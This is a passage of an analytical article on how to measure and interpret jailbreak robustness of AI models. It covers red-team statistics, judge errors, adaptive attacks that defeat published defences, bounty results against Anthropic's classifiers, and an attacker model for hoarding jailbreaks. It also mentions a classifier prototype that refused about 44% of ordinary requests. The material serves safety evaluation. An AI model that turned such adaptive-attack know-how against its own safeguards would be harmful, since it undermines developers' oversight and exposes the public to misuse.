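The institute had separately tested the model's capabilities. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level security tasks. In two of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute also stresses that such capability tests don't necessarily reflect what is available to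 the public.

These figures matter more because experts got past an earlier version of GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. An attacker gains little from a capable model if its safeguards hold, or from a jailbroken model that can't carry out an attack. GPT-5.5 could carry one out, at least against a poorly defended network.

### Reporting results before and after mitigations

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should publish results from tests run both before and after mitigations (safeguards) are applied. Their reason is that tests before mitigation show how much damage a complete failure could do, while tests after mitigation show how likely a failure is under attack.

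*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the researchers' paper, illustrates the argument with four models that are now old. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. On a test of knowledge alone, the two would have looked equally worrying.

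Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests, so a test of compliance alone would not have distinguished them from o1. But they scored lower on chemistry knowledge, at 55% and 45%, so an attacker who got past their safeguards would have gained less. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the ordinary models to answer. These questions are a workable proxy for knowledge, but they could understate what a model would do with its safeguards off.

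Bowen and colleagues want companies to disclose results from before and after mitigation to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for what the public sees. This would help, but two sets of results are a minimum. GPT-5.5 had three configurations: refusal training alone, refusal training with one version of the outer safeguards, and refusal training with a later version. The institute's jailbreak applies only to the second, so a result labeled "after mitigation" is informative only if the report identifies which mitigations were running.

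### Access, skill and effort

OpenAI gave the UK institute inside access well before GPT-5.6. When the institute tested the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI provided prototypes, versions of the model with some protections removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the automated monitors. It also switched off account bans. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without this access.

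By the end of that work, universal jailbreaks needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing them. OpenAI reports that monitoring would therefore probably have flagged a real attacker and eventually led to a ban. That seems plausible, but it is an inference, because bans were turned off during the tests. If an attacker later develops a jailbreak without losing an account, that wouldn't contradict the institute's measurements.

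Testers with access only to the public product have to guess why an attack failed, and may give up on one that was close to working. Results from a closed service are also weak evidence about a model that people can download. Davies reports much less progress on safeguards where attackers can alter the model directly to remove its protections.

Red-team records often give the total hours spent testing, which are easy to confuse with the time needed to break the system. GPT-5's 400 testers spent 9,000 hours in total, or about 22 hours each, but that average doesn't show whether the first jailbreak took one hour or twenty. The institute's figure of six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 is more useful. It suggests that a similar expert could jailbreak that version in about the same time, so a later jailbreak like this would confirm the record.

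Time to break also depends on what the testers already know. The institute's fortyfold improvement was a rise in that time from about 10 minutes to over seven hours. Davies adds that the 10-minute break used a public attack his team already had. An attacker who didn't know about it might have needed much longer, and someone who knew a good attack on the newer model might have needed only minutes. Skill matters less once a jailbreak is public, because people who couldn't have developed it can copy it.

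Where the tests left a gap, readers can't assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models.

### The date

A baseline describes one version on one day, and the product keeps changing under the same name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives separate scores for versions of GPT-5 dated 15 August and 3 October 2025, both later than the launch. In August 2026, ChatGPT was using a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was still using the July version. A report that someone has jailbroken "GPT-5.6 Sol" could concern either version, and a baseline for one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

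The scores reported for older models can also change. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI takes its comparison figures for earlier models from the latest versions of those models and warns that the figures may differ from those it published at launch. Anyone who wants the pre-launch baseline for GPT-5.4 therefore needs the GPT-5.4 card.

Changes after launch can also remove a weakness quickly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation red-teamed ChatGPT Agent after its release and found an attack that took over the computer session the agent was using about half the time. OpenAI fixed the underlying flaws within one business day. A record of the attack without dates could therefore lead a reader to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

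### Coverage of the GPT-5.5 safeguard tests

The safeguards section of the GPT-5.5 card describes three sets of adversarial tests. The table sorts what OpenAI discloses there by the six dimensions.

| Dimension | Biology campaigns | External cyber campaigns | UK institute's cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | High-severity biological misuse | High-severity cyber misuse | Malicious cyber queries supplied by OpenAI |
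| Family of attack | Sustained expert jailbreaking; techniques not stated | Includes long tasks with many steps; techniques not stated | Universal jailbreak, including conversations and tasks with many steps; technique not stated |
| Configuration | Model alone and with classifier; verified jailbreaks blocked in the final version | Several versions; verified jailbreaks blocked in the final version | Version before the last updates; final version not verified |
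| Access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Skill and effort | Experts; hours not stated | Experts; hours not stated | Experts; six hours to develop the jailbreak, total hours not stated |
| Date | Before launch; dates not stated | Before launch; dates not stated | Before the last updates; dates not stated |

OpenAI could publish these missing details, except the techniques, at little risk. Without the hours spent on testing, a reader can't tell whether the external cyber testers tried as hard as the institute did, so it's hard to know how reassuring their blocked jailbreaks are.

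None of the three columns would cover a repeat of the Molotov cocktail jailbreak on GPT-5.5. The closest figure elsewhere in the card is probably the model's 97.9% score for avoiding prohibited answers about violent crime. OpenAI built that test from difficult conversations in ordinary use, so it doesn't measure how long the model would keep refusing someone determined to get the recipe.

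## What a count of failures, or a count of zero, permits one to infer

One confirmed jailbreak proves that a system can be jailbroken, but it doesn't show how often attackers will succeed. A test that finds no jailbreaks puts an upper limit on the success rate if it meets a few conditions, but it doesn't prove that the system is safe, because a test of ordinary size can easily miss a rare weakness.

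### The limit after a clean test

Suppose testers make n independent attempts, each with the same probability p of success. The probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, which is very small if p is high. When no attempt succeeds, statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining value solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Once n is above about 30, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

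| Attempts, none successful | Upper limit on the success rate (95%) | Successes a day at that rate, given a million similar attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

After 3,000 attempts with no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a million similar attempts a day would produce about 1,000 successes. Lowering that upper limit to one success a day would take three million attempts with no successes, which is only practical with automation.

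The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on their methods, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

If one of the 3,000 attempts had succeeded, the limit would be about 0.16% instead of 0.10%, so the two results are statistically close. But a developer who fixes that one jailbreak can't claim the lower limit, because the 3,000 attempts were made on the old system. That claim would require another 3,000 attempts on the repaired system, with no successes.

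### Which attempts the limit covers

Red-team attempts are rarely independent, because a technique that works on one request often works on many others. If a team tries 30 techniques on 100 prohibited requests each and all 3,000 attempts fail, the result is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. Zero successes in 30 gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the share of such techniques that work. OpenAI's 0% for GPT-5.6 covers only one jailbreak, so it gives no useful limit on that share.

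The attempts also have to resemble those the system will face in use, because attackers who can choose their attempts will look for whatever the test left out. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 32B resisted all 100 single-message jailbreaks, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 2.95%. That limit may well be right for single messages, but it did not apply to the four-message attacks, most of which succeeded.

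Even the same question can get a different answer the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When they took only the model's most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

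With that many answers, a judge's rare mistakes could produce a similar rise. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the questions whose answers were all safe. This judge must have made fewer such mistakes, or Olmo's share would have been much higher. If it was equally reliable on all five models, false alarms affected at most 17.9% of the questions, and most of Llama's increase was real.

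Rewording a question can matter as much as repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 questions, without trying to make them more persuasive. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Finding no failures with one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to another.

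### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

Red teams usually find failures, and the developer fixes them. The developer then needs to know how often the system will fail in a way the team hasn't seen. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this, now called the Good–Turing estimate. It is the number of failure types seen exactly once, divided by the number of attempts.

Suppose 2,000 attempts produce 50 failures of nine types, five of which come up repeatedly and four only once each. The Good–Turing estimate is 4/2,000, so about one attempt in 500 should produce a new type of failure. Any of the 2,000 attempts could have come last. Only four would have revealed a new type in that position, because no other attempt produced the same type. The next attempt should have about the same chance of revealing one.

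If the developer has completely fixed all nine types and broken nothing else, that 0.2% is also an estimate of the remaining failure rate. A million similar attempts a day would then produce about 2,000 failures, all of types missing from the record.

Software testers have used the estimate for some time. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to fuzzing, in which one program generates huge numbers of inputs to see whether any crash another. He ran a fuzzer on an image-reading library and treated each path through the library's code as an ecologist would treat a species of insect.

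After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up exactly once, and the chance had fallen to 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library, so a crash would have counted as a new path, and its probability should be no higher than that of finding any new path.

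For the crash alone, the 3/n rule would give a limit about thirty times lower. Good–Turing is more useful when testers have already found some failures and want to know about types they haven't seen. If a red team sorts only failures into types and finds no failures, then no type has been seen once and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. That estimate can mislead the team, which is better off using 3/n.

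Both calculations assume that the inputs are a random sample, but the fuzzer chose new inputs partly based on earlier results. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates still improved as the sample grew. A related forecast was far too low when the fuzzer made a sudden advance. It predicted that the tests would reach 71.7% of the library's statements after 15 minutes, but they reached 83.3%. A red team that discovers a new approach could make an estimate wrong in the same way. Böhme also limits his claims to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and a red team's estimate likewise covers only the kinds of attack it would have tried.

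The result also depends on how the testers define a type of failure. If they file four strange failures under one broad heading, the number of types seen once falls and the system looks better. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest counting a failure as new if the existing mitigations wouldn't stop it. This definition is sensible for a developer because it ties the estimate to the failures that still need mitigation.

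Li and colleagues also address repeated checking. A limit that is wrong 5% of the time at a fixed sample size will be wrong more often if the developer recalculates it every day and stops on the first day it is low enough. Their method produces a limit that holds at every check simultaneously, so the developer can stop at any of them. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter limits than a standard Good–Turing bound. The method still needs test tasks that come from the same distribution as those in use, or that differ from it in a known way.

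### Forecasting from near misses

A count of zero successful jailbreaks doesn't show that some attempts came much closer to working than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses to forecast what will happen when a model receives many more queries.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by sending the query many times and counting the bad answers. They can also calculate the probability that the model will write one particular bad answer, which takes much less computation.

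The testers then rank the queries by elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest probability is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth-highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each of the ten highest probabilities, p, into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of its rarity. The mathematics of extreme values suggests that these points will often lie near a straight line. The researchers extend the line to forecast the probabilities for queries too rare to have appeared in the test.

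A simplified example uses only two of the ten points. Suppose the tenth-highest probability is 10^−4, or 0.01%, and the highest is 10^−3, or 0.1%. A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. Here the exponent went from −4 to −3, a factor of three-quarters, so it should be −2.25 for 10,000 queries and about −1.7 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get the bad answer about 2% of the time, twenty times as often as the worst query in the test.

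The same line can be used to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across the whole deployment. That chance is 1 minus the product of every query's chance of a safe answer, and it can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a bad answer. For example, if each of 100,000 queries had a one in 50,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one would be 86%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now old. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake because it would falsely reassure a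 developer. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These errors matter less because many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average difference between forecast and reality was below two percentage points.

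Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that the model would produce one fixed sentence, so they ignored other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

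When bad answers are rare, testers must sample many complete answers to estimate how often they occur. Angell and colleagues reduce that number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correcting for how much more likely that version was to write each answer. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the ordinary method. A developer could do this with its own model, but most outside testers couldn't, because it requires access to the model's internals.

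The forecasts by Jones and colleagues had a large advantage over real ones because, for each substance, the same automated generator produced both the test queries and the supposed deployment queries, and nobody adjusted the queries in response to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

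Schwarzer and Niekum point to two assumptions that can fail: that the line stays straight up to the deployment scale, and that the test contains examples of the most dangerous kind of query. They give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million and makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts can't be used to predict its behaviour on rare ones, a better method of fitting the line won't help.

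The retest used different models, and offensive first words are a much milder failure than instructions for a chemical weapon, so the retest doesn't show that the original results were wrong. It does suggest that those results depended heavily on the uniform queries. Developers can make test queries more realistic by replaying past conversations to a new model, a method called deployment simulation, but those conversations won't include attacks people haven't invented yet.

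### Judges that miss successes or invent them

All of these calculations also assume that the judge in the red-team test correctly recognised each successful attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies to the judge.

Suppose a judge misses 30% of successful jailbreaks. If the true success rate is p, the judge reports successes at a rate of 0.7p. Zero reported successes in 1,000 attempts puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the reported rate, so the upper limit on the true rate is 0.3% divided by 0.7, or about 0.43%. At a million similar attempts a day, this correction would raise the upper limit from about 3,000 successes to about 4,300.

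A miss rate of 30% is plausible. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels. One of its two test sets contained 330 answers in which a model had not openly refused, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, missed 18 of the 73 and wrongly flagged 30 of the other 257. The best judge, JADES, missed six and wrongly flagged ten. With these miss rates, the limit after 1,000 clean attempts would be about 0.40% for JailbreakBench and 0.33% for JADES.

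Mu ran five of the judges on the same underlying language model, so the results compare judging procedures more than the products as released. The human labels also contain mistakes. But JADES also came first on the other test set, which had 400 answers, so its lead probably isn't due to the choice of data.

False alarms distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeded and a judge wrongly flagged 3.9% of the others, as JADES did in the harder set, the measured success rate would be about 4%, roughly forty times the true rate. The error would usually be smaller in practice, because a well-defended model mostly gives plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

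People can correct false alarms fairly easily by reading the flagged answers. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among thousands of answers the judge marked harmless. A test that reports zero successes has no flagged answers to check, so a careful team would read a sample of the answers marked harmless.

### Comparing success rates from different tests

Tests that report an attack success rate differ in what they count. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for another. For the first attack, the study sampled 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second, it took a single answer to each request.

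This difference alone could explain a gap of that size. An attack that works once in 100 tries has a success rate of 1% if testers count one answer per request. If they count a request as successful when any of 50 answers succeeds, the same attack has a rate of about 40%, and with 392 answers the rate is 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to another Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on that model, which also allowed about 50 tries, the best jailbreak reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent power seems to have come from trying many times.

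Some of the requests weren't harmful, either. One was for an explanation of how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one of ten requests in the political activity category that a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such a list may mean the model is answering reasonable questions.

Attack success rates for different models aren't comparable if the judge's error rates differ between models, even if the same judge is used for all of them. The expected measured success rate is the true success rate times the share of successful attacks the judge catches, plus the true failure rate times the share of failed attacks it wrongly flags as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that attackers break half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured success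 rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These rates follow if the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. They recommend that testers report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each type of attack.

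Judges may also define success differently. Among the six that Mu compared, JailbreakRadar can count an incomplete or fictionalised answer as a success if it makes useful progress towards the harmful request. StrongReject scores an answer by how specific and convincing it is. A vague but willing reply could therefore raise the attack success rate in one study but not in another.

Models tested under the same conditions can still be compared, as in FAR.AI's leaderboard test. Uneven judging might shift the totals somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

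Comparing a developer's pre-launch results with outsiders' post-launch results is much riskier. If the developer counts one answer per request and the outsiders keep trying until something works, the success rate could rise from 1% to 98% without any change in the model, the attack or the judge.

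## What changes when attackers adapt to the safeguards

Attackers who keep trying learn from their failures. They drop what the safeguards catch, build on what nearly worked, and reuse a successful jailbreak until it stops working. If they share it, other people can build on it too. An adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the particular safeguards it faces, therefore differs greatly from a random sample from a list of known attacks.

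A lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 combinations. A tester who makes 3,000 random guesses will probably fail every time, and can correctly report that random guesses almost never work. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can solve the dials one by one in at most 40 tries, and can then open the lock every time. The tester's finding is still correct, but it applies only to people who guess at random.

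Attackers can learn from a safeguard's refusals and partial answers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's red team sending thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed system that had refused to help make a lethal mixture. The system eventually gave them a recipe. Nearly all of those attempts presumably failed, but the team needed only one to work.

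### Twelve published defences, retested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences against attacks adapted to each one in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They picked the attack most likely to work against each defence and let it improve over many attempts. The success rate rose above 90% against most of the 12, although most of the defences' inventors had reported rates near zero. Researchers usually get such low figures by testing a defence against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic attack program that hasn't been adjusted to it.

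Two of the defences, which give the model extra reminders of its task, let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. The most resistant of the four filters let through 71% of the adaptive attacks. Keeping a defence secret helped a little. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

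The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every task. The comparison somewhat favors the participants, since a task counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, but a released chatbot also faces many attackers.

Most of the 12 retests concern prompt injection, and only two clearly concern jailbreaks by the user. Adaptive attacks beat the defences in those two retests 98% and 100% of the time. Both were research defences tested in isolation, so a commercial product with several layers of defence and account bans could do better.

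The retests are also relevant to Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier, which was never tested against an attack designed to beat it. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also been trained on example attacks, in the hope that they would stop other attacks too. Peng and colleagues' result may still be a good guide to how well a fix works against people who reuse and reword old jailbreaks, but it is probably a poor guide to how well the fix works against someone who sets out to beat it.

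### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has tested one of its safeguards against adaptive attackers several times and published the results. Its Constitutional Classifiers check what users send to the company's Claude models and what the models answer, and block dangerous content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of rules about what is allowed.

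*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first round of testing. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get a prototype to answer ten prohibited questions in detail. About 183 people actively participated over two months. The researchers estimate from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,200 to 7,400). None of the 113 reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

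However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic had also built a lighter version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It tested this version with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks, and 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the model without classifiers. The evidence for the lighter version therefore came from an automated test, while the long human test had been run on the prototype.

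An error in the surrounding software made it look as though one tester had found a universal jailbreak of the prototype. The error could let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The best-scoring testers mostly gained their points by exploiting weaknesses in the automated grading, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that attackers target the weakest component. This also counts in the prototype's favour, because fooling a grader doesn't help a real attacker.

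In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demo for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. The demo probably used the lighter version or something close to it, since that version had also covered chemical weapons.

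If Anthropic had stopped after five days, it could have reported finding no universal jailbreak in hundreds of thousands of attempts. The classifiers didn't change between the fifth day and the seventh, but the attackers learned more, and some may have tried harder because Anthropic added prize money on the third day.

Anthropic points out that the demo was easier to break than a real product. A grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. With a real product, the company would also normally investigate suspicious accounts and update its classifiers. Both points are fair, but a real attacker can also take much longer than a week.

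In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the old design in early 2026 and introduced three successors. The tests used eight questions, and to count as high-risk, a jailbreak had to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Testing | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
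|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4, after 27 hours each on average | 0.073% |
| First successor | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Second successor | 569,000 queries | 5 | None reported in the bounty programme; outside experts found some | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 queries, about 1,700 hours | 1, after 30 hours | None | 0.050% |

The four universal jailbreaks of the old design are consistent with the first record because the system had changed. The prototype refused ordinary requests about 600 times as often as the version in the table. Sharma and colleagues had shown that a very strict classifier could hold off 183 people for two months, but not that a classifier with a refusal rate customers would accept could do the same. Someone who remembered only "3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak" could easily have missed this difference.

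The numbers for the final version look much better, but they rest on a small number of jailbreaks. If it had been no stronger than the old design, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. They would have found 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't. The final version's testers also had better instructions and a top reward of $35,000, which is a reason to judge its results more favorably. The final version may well be stronger, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that it is.

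Bounty hunters testing the second successor reported no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks of the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Software faults also caused problems again. Cunningham and colleagues write that bugs in the infrastructure "can create effective jailbreaks", and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. They also warn that relying on machine-generated tests alone can produce classifiers that fit those tests too closely. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, written for a wider audience, mentions one universal jailbreak of the first generation but omits the four from the retest, so readers need the paper to see how the old design performed.

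The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks of both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. However, the attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. The institute told both companies about it before publishing.

### Effort to break

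An attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers tried, so it can go out of date as soon as attackers try something else. Effort to break measures the expert hours, queries or money needed to find a working jailbreak. It stays useful for longer because the testers can adapt too, and their hours include failed attempts and changes of plan.

Measuring the effort needed to jailbreak a system is also informative when every system can eventually be broken. The AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would give them all the same result. But simple public jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. In FAR.AI's test of four leading models, the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold.

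Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether a defence could be broken at all, and didn't measure how much effort it took. They argue that a defence that can be broken by a cluster of GPUs running for 24 hours shouldn't count as secure in the sense that good encryption is. That standard is reasonable for a defence that has to work alone. But if a company monitors its accounts, every extra hour of attempts gives it another chance to notice the attacker. Effort matters much less for a model that people have downloaded, because they can work on it unobserved.

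In the institute's best-known comparison, the time testers needed to jailbreak a system rose from 10 minutes for the first system to more than seven hours for the second. The comparison covers biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The testers had to invent a new jailbreak for the second system, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. But the institute measured how often the models complied, and it warns that compliance doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

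The institute doesn't name the two systems, so they may come from different companies. Davies reports that his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some recent models and about five hours for others, depending on the developer. That difference could explain much of the fortyfold rise. It is safer to read the comparison as evidence that a determined developer can greatly slow jailbreaking than as evidence of an industry-wide trend.

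The most recent exact figure is for hacking, so it can't extend the biology comparison. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that the institute's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, which matches the time OpenAI gives for GPT-5.5. Davies's figure for requests outside biology was only about 10 minutes, so strong protection may have spread to another subject. But that figure came from a different model and a broader mix of requests, so the two are only loosely comparable.

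Experts can also do more in an hour as their attacks improve. Davies says his team has responded to each improvement in safeguards with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects attacks to keep getting more complex. If the same team still needs six hours to break the safeguards two years from now, the safeguards will probably have improved a lot, because the team's attacks will have improved too.

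The first jailbreak also tends to come sooner in a larger exercise, because one of the many testers is likely to get lucky early. Of the four versions tested, the final version of Anthropic's classifiers went longest before its first high-risk jailbreak, at 30 hours, but it also received the fewest queries. Cunningham and colleagues therefore prefer to compare jailbreaks per thousand queries, which corrects for the size of the exercise but not for the skill of the testers.

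The hours spent finding a jailbreak also don't measure how useful it is. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two attacks. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one and 49% under the other. An attacker might have to spend many more hours to find a jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities intact, so a record should include both the effort and the model's remaining ability.

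The effort needed to jailbreak a model falls once a working jailbreak becomes public and others can copy it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that some of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test used building blocks from public forums and code repositories that a person could find in about fifteen minutes. A measured effort of seven hours is therefore an estimate for people who have to work out a jailbreak themselves, and a single public post can make it outdated even if the model hasn't changed.

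### Jailbreaks that attackers keep for later

Some attackers may have jailbreaks that they aren't using yet. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, argues that attackers can gain more by waiting because a later AI model will be more useful to misuse. The risk is that the jailbreak stops working in the meantime.

In the model, the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months. Its value if it works grows by one unit each time the capabilities of AI models double, which takes d months. After a wait of w months, the expected value is

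2^(−w/h) × (1 + w/d),

where using it immediately is worth 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait, w = h/ln 2 − d, or about 1.44h − d. If that is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak now.

The essay takes its doubling time of 4.3 months from measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. At that rate, waiting to use a jailbreak raises its expected value only if its half-life is longer than about three months. A jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months has the highest expected value when used after 13 months, about 1.9 times that of immediate use. One with a half-life of two months has the highest expected value when used immediately.

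Much therefore depends on how long jailbreaks last, and we have little evidence about unreported ones. OpenAI's earlier cyber jailbreaks failed on GPT-6 Astra, about two months after GPT-5.6 came out, which suggests that known jailbreaks don't last long at OpenAI. A secret one could last longer, because engineers haven't trained the safeguards against it. The essay mentions an estimate that secret software flaws survive for a median of about five years. With that half-life, the formula gives a recommended wait of almost seven years, which is hard to believe for products that companies replace every few months.

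The essay's two main assumptions are that attackers plan ahead in this way and that developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack. According to the essay, the second may be false for some models, which remain vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, and the value of misuse might level off or grow faster than linearly.

The formula leaves out some ordinary reasons to use a jailbreak sooner. A criminal may need the money this month, or worry that a rival will use the same jailbreak first. It also assumes the jailbreak is used only once, although an attacker could use it sparingly on the current model and again on the next one. The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, only the judgement that some well-funded groups probably are.

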